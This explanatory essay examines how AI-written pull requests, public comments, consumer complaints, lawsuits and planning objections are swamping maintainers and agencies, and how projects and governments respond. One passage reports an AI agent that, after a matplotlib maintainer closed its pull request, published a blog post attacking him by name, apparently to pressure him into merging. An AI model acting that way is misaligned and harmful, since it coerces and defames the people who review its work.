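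AI helps with reviewing too. Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey said it cuts their review time by more than 40% and halves the time they spend writing code. If a review takes 40% less time, a maintainer can do two-thirds more of them. That would not have been enough to keep up at DataFusion, where the number of newcomers tripled.

### Caps, questions and closed doors

In June 2026 GitHub began to let projects cap the number of pull requests an outsider can have open at once. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that someone who reaches the cap has to close one, or get one merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. DataFusion set its limit at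 three. Lamb finds that contributors now have to decide which of their changes matter most and explain why.

The cap is a little like the limit on economists, who can send only two signals to employers across the whole job market. It is looser, though, because a GitHub user gets a separate allowance at every project and can use it again whenever a pull request closes. GitHub says it is exploring ways to deal with people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects.

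A cap also doesn't stop people who send only one pull request. Raskin and colleagues found 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors, most of whom had sent only one. Even if each author had been limited to one across all 76 projects, maintainers would still have received 1,074.

Lamb's other approach is to spend about as much effort on a pull request as its author did. He closes pull requests when the author ignores his comments or replies with unedited output from an agent. If he thinks a change is worth having, he asks the author to read it and explain it in their own words. After a few rounds of this, one author cut 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. DataFusion also moved its automatic tests to contributors' own GitHub accounts, so the tests use the contributors' allowance of computing time. The tests had sometimes waited more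 than seven hours to start, but after the move they took minutes.

Kubernetes, a large project that runs software across many computers, has a similar rule. Contributors who use AI must test, understand and explain their changes, and answer review comments themselves, according to the developer Schmalbach. Stenberg asks people who report vulnerabilities to write the first paragraph of the report themselves and include a program that triggers the flaw.

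An agent can meet some of these requests more easily than others. It can write an explanation in seconds, and Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, complains that his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. A program that triggers a flaw is more useful, because the maintainer can run it and see whether it works, regardless of who or what wrote it. But such a program doesn't help a maintainer judge whether a new feature is a good idea.

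Many projects ask contributors to say whether they used AI. In a survey of cloud software projects by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, more than half of respondents wanted disclosure to be compulsory in every case. But contributors have good reason to hide their use of AI, because some projects refuse AI-generated code altogether. The AI library transformers refuses it from first-time contributors, so a newcomer who used AI can get a review there only by hiding it, since disclosing it leads to automatic rejection. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey said they never mention using AI.

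A few projects now vet new contributors before reviewing their code. The terminal program Ghostty uses a system called Vouch, in which someone has to vouch for new contributors before they can submit anything. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created both, complains that AI agents have removed the effort that used to hold back bad submissions, though he doesn't object to AI itself and Ghostty's maintainers use it every day. Newcomers now have to earn someone's trust, which an agent can't do for them by writing more code. But those who know nobody at the project have to find someone who will vouch for them.

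Some projects have stopped taking outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes Flue, a toolkit for building AI agents, which automatically closes every pull request from an outsider and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. In both projects, the maintainers use their own agents to write the code. Vercel still accepts outside code for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, but its own agents now do much of the work. In late June, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Four weeks after Vercel introduced the agents, they were writing 25–35% of merged changes and closing 70–80% of issues.

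The Vercel engineer Lars Grammel argues that maintainers trust an agent when they have written its instructions and seen it succeed at the same kind of task many times. They know nothing about how a stranger's agent works. If an agent is going to write the code anyway, the stranger's most useful contribution is a good description of the problem, and a pull request just adds code that somebody has to check. This seems right for small fixes but is less convincing for large changes, where a contributor may have spent months learning something the maintainers don't know well. Running agents also costs money, which Vercel can afford more easily than a volunteer can, especially when some open-source authors are losing the website visitors who brought in their income.

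### What newcomers lose

Many projects label some easy tasks "Good first issue" and leave them for newcomers. An experienced maintainer could often do one of these tasks faster than review a newcomer's attempt. Maintainers leave them undone so that new people can learn how the project works and perhaps stay.

In February 2026 an AI agent took one of these tasks at matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. It opened a pull request with a small speed improvement under the account crabby-rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project wanted contributions from humans. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

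Shambaugh writes, in a summary included in Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), that the agent acted autonomously, but a reader replied that we can't know this without seeing the prompt. The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and shared the file of instructions that set its personality, but such a file can't show whether they also told it to write the post. Such attacks seem to be rare. Only 4.1% of the contributors in the study by Raskin and colleagues objected at all when a maintainer flagged or closed their pull request, and most of those objections were presumably much milder. But an agent can write a personal attack as easily as a patch, and among the hundreds of pull requests a volunteer turns down, one such response is enough to upset them for days.

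The pull request itself is a more common problem. The improvement may have been fine, but the task was meant to teach someone, and agents could quickly use up all such tasks. Lamb used to put newcomers first because DataFusion needed more contributors and teaching them was an investment in the project. Now the project has more code than it can review, so he gives priority to pull requests that other contributors have approved, and to those from people who use the software, people who have contributed before, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history.

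Lamb admits that this leaves newcomers needing a record to get a review and a review to get a record. He replies that motivated people will find a way, and that open source matters less as a place to learn now that anyone can learn from an AI tool. Longtime contributors, he adds, had been waiting weeks for reviews while he dealt with strangers, and the project was losing their attention as a result.

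His last point is strong, because someone has to wait and regular contributors have done more to earn a quick answer. The claim that motivated people will find a way is harder to test, because there is no record of those who give up. Newcomers also do a lot of the work in some projects. In 2026, 43 people wrote code for curl's release 8.22.0, and 29 of them had never written code for curl before. Most of them may never return, but if curl had reviewed only its regular contributors' work, it would have lost two-thirds of the people who wrote code for that release.

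Stenberg was once a newcomer. In November 1996 a Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula, posted about a hundred lines of code for downloading web pages. Stenberg found it within days and emailed him some fixes. He had no record with the project and, by his own account, didn't know how the web's protocol worked. Sagula wasn't very interested in dealing with the fixes, so Stenberg took over the program, which later became curl. Stenberg would have failed most of Lamb's tests but passed the first, because he was using the program to fetch exchange rates for a chat room.

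That test seems fairer to newcomers than tests based on an account's history, and it may also be harder to cheat. An account that had done almost nothing since 2018 sent Neil three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. The changes were harmless and correct, but he closed all three because he thought their author only wanted the credit. The account was old enough to pass a test based on age. GitHub also plans to let projects lift the cap automatically for people who have had one pull request merged, which would give anyone with an agent another reason to start with spelling corrections.

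## Public comment: the Southern California clean-air vote and federal rulemaking

A US federal agency has less freedom to ignore comments on a rule it has proposed than a maintainer has to close pull requests unread. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, let anyone interested send written comments, and consider them before it decides. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. Individuals, companies and campaign groups can all comment, and the website regulations.gov, which more than 200 agencies use, accepts anonymous comments.

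When the agency issues the final rule, it has to give its reasons and answer the significant comments, roughly those that would justify changing the rule if they were right. Opponents can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored such a comment. An engineer who shows that a proposed safety test doesn't work may therefore have more influence than 50,000 people who write that they dislike the proposal. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. Officials also don't have to read every copy of an identical letter. Texifter, which sells comment-sorting software, quotes advice to that effect from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work.

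According to the Federalist Society's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, the public tends to see commenting as voting, while regulators mostly want technical information. But regulators may also respond to how many people comment. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord reports that agencies are more likely to address a concern about who gains and who loses from a rule when more people raise it. This doesn't prove that agencies respond to the numbers themselves, because a concern that many people share may also be a better one.

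Elected officials have a reason to count public comments. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". An official learns less from a letter that an agent can write in seconds, just as an employer learns less from a cover letter written that way.

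### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years preparing two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which contribute to the region's smog. The rules set manufacturers a target for electric heat pumps that rose from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036. They also charged a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

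The Southern California air agency's board normally receives fewer than ten comments on an item. Before its June 2025 vote on proposed clean-air rules, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Two months later Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the emails in a sponsored article in a trade magazine. He had hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertised an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to confirm CiviClick's role, in a report that Government Technology also ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

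Several of the emails came from the same CiviClick address but carried different people's names. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments to ask whether they knew about them. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the message and three said they knew nothing about it.

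Three denials justify an investigation, but they are weak evidence about the other 20,000 messages. Even if the five people were a random sample of the senders, the share of messages sent without consent could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, since someone who discovers a forged letter has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending one. One of the three may also have pressed a button on a web page months earlier and forgotten. The district said it couldn't draw a definite conclusion.

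CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has said the campaign contacted more than half a million people from the company's database. If so, about one in 25 of them sent a message. Klink says the campaign informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy to object. If that is how it worked, most of the senders were real people who agreed with a letter someone else had written, and the campaign removed nearly all of the effort of commenting without forging anything.

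Nobody has established what AI contributed either. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied using it for this campaign, though CiviClick offers AI tools that personalise messages. Others have presented AI's role as fact. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments". (Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous views of many people.) According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a coalition of local governments told legislators that a consultant "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails" and that "many" people had disowned them; the district had heard from only three people who did.

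In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. Groups that had supported the rules built a searchable database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, so residents could look themselves up. The groups say most of the comments in it came in bulk from CiviClick and a second firm, Swing Strategies. The database may help identify more people who never agreed to comment, but it can't show how common they are, because people who did send a message have little reason to report it.

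It is also hard to tell whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink says they made a massive difference, but a consultant has good reason to say so. The board voted 7–5 against the rules, so two opponents would have had to switch for them to pass. Those seven had plenty of other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Many of the opponents among the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about the cost of adapting their homes.

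### Disputed comments in other places

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where air regulators plan to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent the regulators at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group that campaigned against the rules. Takemura adds that ten people denied sending comments that arrived through a campaign run by Speak4, a firm that advertises its use of AI. In spring 2026 the regulators' staff recommended a one-year delay. Eighty-five letters might stand out to a local board used to receiving a handful, though a large federal agency would hardly notice them.

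In Ohio, public opposition can be enough to stop a project. Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the state's Power Siting Board refused a permit for a 94-megawatt solar farm because it failed to serve the public interest, although it met every other legal requirement. Kowalski (2026) had already reported in *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* that the developer had found at least 34 comments from people who had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. The board acknowledged the problem but said there was substantial opposition even without those comments. That may be true, but a board that decides partly on how many people object needs some way of knowing how many there are.

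New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, went further and examined all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. According to *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026), about 60% of the comments were copies of one letter supporting the project, sent from roughly 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700 or so, mostly opposing it, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials and organisations, and several of those officials said they had never authorised them.

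Those figures show that both sides had organised, but not which comments were forged. The nine thousand addresses could belong to nearly as many supporters, each sending a ready-made letter. But some residents said that after canvassers for the project approached them, their names had appeared on supportive comments without their permission. The 17 addresses could belong to forgers, or to groups that collected and uploaded their members' comments. Torrez wrote that the evidence didn't establish who was responsible for any particular comment, and he asked the state's environment department to mark the suspicious ones as unverified. Bowling's report doesn't mention AI in connection with any of them.

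### Fake comments before chatbots

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites, and received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake and came from more than one source, although Marcum and Paine describe the comments as largely the work of a bot farm. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, most of them in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student had filed another 7.7 million against repeal, using software that invented names and addresses.

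The broadband companies' campaign spent $4.2 million on its comments, or about 50 cents each. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters, for instance by offering gift cards and prize draws, but found it easier to fabricate people's consent. The student's comments cost almost nothing. So by 2017 it already took very little money or effort to file millions of comments, if most of them could repeat the same few texts. Some forgers swapped phrases within a template to make their comments look different, but the data scientist Jeff Kao worked out the template and traced more than a million comments to it.

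In 2019, the federal government was collecting comments on Idaho's proposal to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on comments about similar proposals and used it to write and submit 1,001 new ones. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. When he asked people to identify the machine-written comments in a sample, they did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the government which comments were his and asked it to disregard them.

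Unlike most of the 2017 fakes, Weiss's comments differed from one another, and this variety is probably the main thing AI adds. An official can read one copy of a form letter and record that 20,000 people sent it. If an AI rewrites the letter 20,000 times, the sender spends hardly any more than before, but the official needs 667 hours to read every version at two minutes each.

Genuine interest in federal rules has probably grown too. Marcum and Paine counted the comments on rules that agencies had published on regulations.gov. The annual average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The increase came from a few controversial rules that attracted enormous numbers of comments, not from agencies opening more dockets (the public files on proposed rules). Most of this growth came before ChatGPT, so a count of 100,000 comments on a docket isn't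 evidence that a machine wrote them.

### One comment that counted as 999,999

Until September 2026, anyone could make a federal rule look controversial with a single comment. People who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could state how many people or organisations it represented. This was useful to groups delivering thousands of signatures in one file, but the website added any number entered, up to 999,999, to the docket's total without checking it.

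Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad demonstrated this in July 2026 and described it in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). They chose a notice about public land management that had 310 comments, submitted their own comment with a file attached, and entered 999,999. By the next day, the notice's comment total had passed a million.

They were looking into a proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that would give political appointees more say over federal research grants. News organisations had reported about 500,000 comments on it, and AIP, which publishes science policy news, gave the figure as 496,769. The real number was about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad had underestimated it in July, when they thought the total was close to the 50,000 or so comments that OMB had published by then. Although the reported totals were inflated, most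 commenters probably did oppose the proposal, because an analysis of the published comments found that about 95% were against it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question on 4 September but didn't correct the old totals, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two numbers were close for most rules but very far apart for a few, and the reasons for the large gaps varied.

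| Docket | Comments received | Comments posted | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably inflated entries |
| Public land notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly Marcum and Haddad's test |
| Safety order for one aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, but probably an inflated entry |
| Environmental Protection Agency's water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | Probably mostly form letters, since the agency posts one copy for each campaign |

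If removing the question stops established organisations from filing for their members in bulk, they will tell each member to file separately, which takes members more effort and gives officials more to sort. A reader of the July post examined attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found that established organisations never inflated their numbers. They wanted to persuade the agency and couldn't risk being caught lying. The reader suggested allowing bulk filing only for organisations that give a tax number. This seems sensible, since organisations were honest to protect their reputations, even though the form did nothing to prevent inflated numbers.

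### Checking who wrote a comment

The South Coast case suggests that agencies should confirm authorship before they accept a comment, because 167 of the 172 people staff contacted afterwards never answered. The district is considering a system that requires human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment website in August, after the first reports of fraud, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

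The simplest check is to email the commenter a link to click. This would stop someone from using a stranger's real email address without access to the account. It wouldn't stop someone who combines the stranger's name with a new email address, and an agent that can read its user's email can click the link. A personhood credential, a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person without revealing who, would be harder to get around.

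Any check also puts off some honest people. Kelly Hickler, a planner who has written a guide to public meetings that people can join online, told Planning Magazine that online comments brought in caregivers, people with disabilities and shift workers. She worries that some of them will stay away if they have to give more personal data, and suggests asking only for a ZIP code. But anyone who has bought a list of names and addresses could also supply one easily.

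California responded to forged comments with a statute, signed on 30 September 2026, which specifies that AI systems aren't "members of the public" with a right to comment (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may use AI for their own comments as long as they don't send more than a person ordinarily would. The statute also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part.

Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, cited the South Coast emails as a reason for it. But if CiviClick didn't use AI, as Clevinger says, the ban on faking participation wouldn't have covered the emails even if every one had been forged. The committee's analysis noted that no government agency was treating AI systems as people, so the effect of redefining "person" was unclear. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because officials have no reliable way to tell who used AI, and might question or ignore real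 people on suspicion alone. The statute lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies have to provide, but the committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they wouldn't help with emails.

Confirming authorship also can't show how much a commenter cares. Suppose all 20,000 South Coast emails came from residents who had read a ready-made letter and clicked "send". They would all pass the check, but the board would still be comparing emails that took a few seconds with a comment that someone else had spent an evening writing.

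### Counting people and counting arguments

Agencies could make their comment totals harder to misread by also publishing how many different texts the comments contained and how many senders had confirmed their identity. In 2021 the Administrative Conference addressed mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in one of the four recommendations announced in *Adoption of Recommendations*. It encouraged agencies to use software that finds duplicates, and to let people whose names had appeared on comments without their consent ask for a correction. In October 2026 the Conference asked for public comment on how agencies process comments. It can only advise agencies, but it could usefully recommend a standard way to count comments.

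Even without AI, removing duplicates can leave an agency with most of the comments still to read. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) sorted about 51,000 of the comments on the grant rules. They found 210 letter-writing campaigns, but form letters made up only about 16% of the comments they sorted. If OMB had read each form letter once, it would still have had roughly 43,000 other comments to read.

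Grouping comments by argument would help more and would fit what the law requires. If 5,000 people make the same point in different words, the agency can answer it once, and a forger gains little by making it another 5,000 times. But with tens of thousands of comments, a language model will probably do the grouping. If it puts the engineer's objection to the safety test in a group called "concerns about safety", the agency may never answer it, and a court may strike down the rule. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, describes a related worry that agencies will find it harder to explain and defend decisions they use AI to make. Officials would at least need to check samples from each group and read the comments that don't fit any group.

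Grouping is also less useful against someone who uses AI to produce new arguments. An AI agent could write a hundred long technical objections to a rule, each with its own studies and calculations, and the agency would have to work out which were significant. The agency could ask commenters for their data and sources, much as curl's maintainers ask for a program that triggers a reported flaw, but checking whether a study supports a claim takes much longer than running a program. Some of the objections may well be right, in which case the public benefits from the extra work.

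None of this would have shown the South Coast board what its residents wanted. Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they came from about one resident in 850, and people who answer a campaign's email aren't typical. A random survey of 1,000 residents would have given a better estimate, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if those who answered resembled those who didn't. Many respondents would have known nothing about the rules, so the district might have had to pay a smaller random group to spend a weekend hearing from both sides. A survey also gives a tenant who never chooses a water heater the same weight as a homeowner who might have to rewire a house to install one, and the board would still have needed comments to learn about the rewiring.

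## Complaints and objections from people with a real grievance

Someone who finds a stranger's debt on their credit report has a stronger claim to an official's time than someone who clicks "send" on a campaign's letter about water heaters. Complaint offices, planning departments and courts exist partly to hear people with real grievances. But governments staffed them for the number of people who got through the paperwork, and many people with good cases never did. AI tools now do much of that paperwork, which makes it easier to file both good cases and weak ones.

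### Complaints about credit reports

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's debts for lenders to consult. It passes most complaints to the company concerned, which normally has 15 days to answer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) and its predecessors give these totals:

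| Year | Complaints received | Compared with two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 times |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.7 times |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 4.0 times |

The number of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is still growing. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026) reports that the bureau sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints in the first nine months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. The figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies.

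*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints to the CFPB had risen fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people who finally had the tools to file. Chen gives no starting date, but a fivefold rise since 2023 would fit the official figures. The explanation has much weaker support. Chen credits it to the researcher Chris Schmitz, but Schmitz and two colleagues write in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that they can't tell from their 84 cases of surging demand how much of the increase AI caused.

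Complaints to the CFPB nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2025, 88% of complaints concerned credit reports. An industry of credit repair companies charges people to get bad entries removed from these reports. The CFPB blames these companies for many duplicate and fraudulent complaints, and says some of them hide their role in filing. It also blames social media influencers and AI agents that file complaints on their own. The GAO couldn't verify any of this, and the CFPB declined to answer its questions about the data.

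Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* compared the 3.8 million complaint texts that the CFPB has published since 2015 and found that 43% came from templates. Those complaints were probably not written with AI, since copying a template doesn't require it and a chatbot would normally write a new version each time.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in financial complaints by late 2024. If AI wrote 18% of all the complaints in 2024, and nobody would have sent those complaints otherwise, it would account for about 570,000 of that year's increase of 1.5 million, or a little over a third. The real share was probably lower, since some of those people would have complained anyway, but it may well have grown since.

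Credit repair can't explain the whole increase either. Complaints about everything except credit reports came to about 830,000 in 2025, more than twice the total for all subjects in 2019.

### Did the complaints deserve an answer?

In 2025, companies responded to 37% of the complaints they received by correcting a record or offering some other non-monetary help. They returned about 470,000 complaints, or 8%, as suspected fraud. One credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns, so the 8% may mostly reflect that company's policy.

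Neither a correction nor a refusal proves whether a complaint was justified. A company may delete an entry because that is cheaper than investigating it. ProPublica found that by October 2025 the credit bureau TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before, and its competitor Experian had also cut back sharply. More of the complaints may have been baseless by then, but the CFPB had also become much weaker, so the companies had less to fear from refusing.

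WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that payments to consumers rose by 12% in 2025, to about $105 million, while complaints rose by 108%. Former CFPB employees suspect that companies no longer expect the agency to act. They may be right, but complaints about credit reports hardly ever end in a payment, so a large increase in them would lower the average payment per complaint anyway.

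Some evidence suggests that AI helps people who use it to write complaints. Shin and Kim (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, ran an AI detector on more than 820,000 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Companies were more likely to grant relief when AI had probably helped write the complaint, and experiments supported the idea that the better writing was the reason. If so, some people with equally valid complaints had been denied relief because of how they wrote.

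### Suing without a lawyer

Court records give more detail about what happens after people file. Anyone may bring a civil case in a US federal court without a lawyer. The filing fee is $405, but a court can waive it. The plaintiff must also write a complaint that sets out a plausible legal case.

For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer didn't fall, so many of the additional cases probably came from people who would otherwise not have sued. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged almost none of those from before ChatGPT and 18% of those from early 2026.

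Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI detectors are unreliable and that household debt was rising in the same years. Rising debt would add self-represented defendants, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly, while the number with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled. The paper also points out that in 2025 federal agencies dropped many of the consumer and civil rights cases they used to bring, which left people to sue for themselves. That explanation is harder to rule out, because the largest jump in filings came in the same year.

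*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares prisoners' court cases with other people's, because prisoners use the same courts but presumably have little access to chatbots. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of cases with a self-represented party rose by 6.6 percentage points more among other people's cases than among prisoners', or 5.7 points more after allowing for the earlier trend. The comparison rules out explanations such as a change in how courts record cases. But it doesn't rule out changes in debt or law enforcement, which mostly affect people outside prison. Also, about nine in ten prisoners' cases already involved someone without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, a company that makes tests of legal AI.

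The comparison between different kinds of case is more convincing. In civil rights cases, where plaintiffs often have to write a complaint from scratch, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26% to 38%. In California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear, the number of cases didn't rise. If hard times explained the increase in civil rights cases, small claims should have increased too. A chatbot would make less difference in small claims courts because it saves little work on a one-page form.

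### More citations and more dismissals

To study how these cases turn out, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used features of the writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths, to flag complaints that AI had probably helped draft. Among complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the flagged ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the rest. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints didn't win more often, though only 47 of their cases had reached a clear judgment.

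These percentages cover only cases that have ended, which probably exaggerates the gap. AI use was growing, so the flagged cases were probably newer on average, and a new case that has already ended is likely to be one a judge dismissed early. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by following every case for the same 180 days, and found little change in the quality of cases people brought without lawyers.

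If the quality of cases stayed the same while their number nearly doubled, nearly twice as many people with a good case are reaching a court. That is still a small number. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that people without lawyers very rarely win. Most of the flagged plaintiffs weren't habitual litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of them appeared only once or for the first time, compared with 70% of the others.

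The courts' work has grown faster than the number of cases. The average case without a lawyer now generates 23 entries in the court's records, such as motions, replies and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 17. Because there are also more cases, the number of entries per court is 158% higher than before AI.

### Objecting to a neighbour's building plans

In Britain, people can object when someone applies to build near them. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, spent hundreds of hours trying to object to a conversion near their home and decided it was close to impossible without expensive help. According to O'Reilly, they then built Objector, an AI tool that compares an application with planning policy and writes an objection in minutes. The Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* gives the price as £45 for a full application.

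An AI tool that helps residents write planning objections can also help the council. Planning officers have to decide on planning grounds, such as traffic or loss of light, and must disregard complaints about falling house prices. A resident who knows that lorries get stuck on a corner may not know that this counts as a highway safety concern. If the tool explains this to the resident, they can include it in their objection, and the officer learns something useful about the corner.

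Other residents have used AI to send far more material than anyone can use. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes one person in the Midlands who sent more than 500 emails, all apparently AI-generated, about a single application for new homes. They included a 160-page report, full of errors, on the developer's 35-page transport statement. Planners have to read every comment, and at two minutes a page that report would take more than five hours. The resident may have had a good point about traffic, but repeating it did not strengthen it.

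Nobody appears to have counted AI-written objections nationally, so it is hard to know how common such cases are. But making letters easier to write will probably help opponents of new homes more than supporters. Neighbours already know how a building will affect them, while most of its future residents don't know they will live there and so have no reason to ask an AI to write in its favour. The government is testing an AI tool to help officers assess applications, which may save them time but won't produce letters from future residents.

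### Who gives up

The usual defence of paperwork is that people with weak claims won't bother with it. The best support for this comes from an Indonesian experiment by Alatas and colleagues, which randomly assigned 400 villages to one of two ways of choosing who would receive a cash transfer. In some villages, the government screened households automatically. In the others, households had to apply at a registration site and then faced the same asset test. Recipients in the villages that required applications were poorer, with consumption about a fifth lower. But making the trip to the site longer didn't improve the selection any further.

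Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the opposite effect in the United States when the Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. Suppose 100 people near an office used to apply and 50 got benefits. After it closed, 90 would apply and 42 would get them. If those 90 fared as well as before, eight of the ten people who gave up would have qualified. Some of the eight who missed out may instead have applied without help and filled in the form badly, but either way the closure kept benefits from people entitled to them. The closures affected people with little education and moderately severe conditions most.

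The Indonesian application was fairly simple and mainly put off households that expected to be refused. An American disability application, by contrast, is long and complicated, and the disability itself may make it harder to complete. Its burden was therefore heaviest for some of the people the programme was meant to help, the reverse of what Spence's signal or Nichols and Zeckhauser's ordeal requires.

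*Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) divides administrative burdens into three kinds: learning what help exists and who qualifies, filling in forms and collecting documents, and enduring the stress and stigma of dealing with officials. It argues that governments often impose these burdens deliberately, because making a benefit hard to claim is easier than abolishing it. AI can reduce all three by explaining the rules, completing the form and following up after a rejection.

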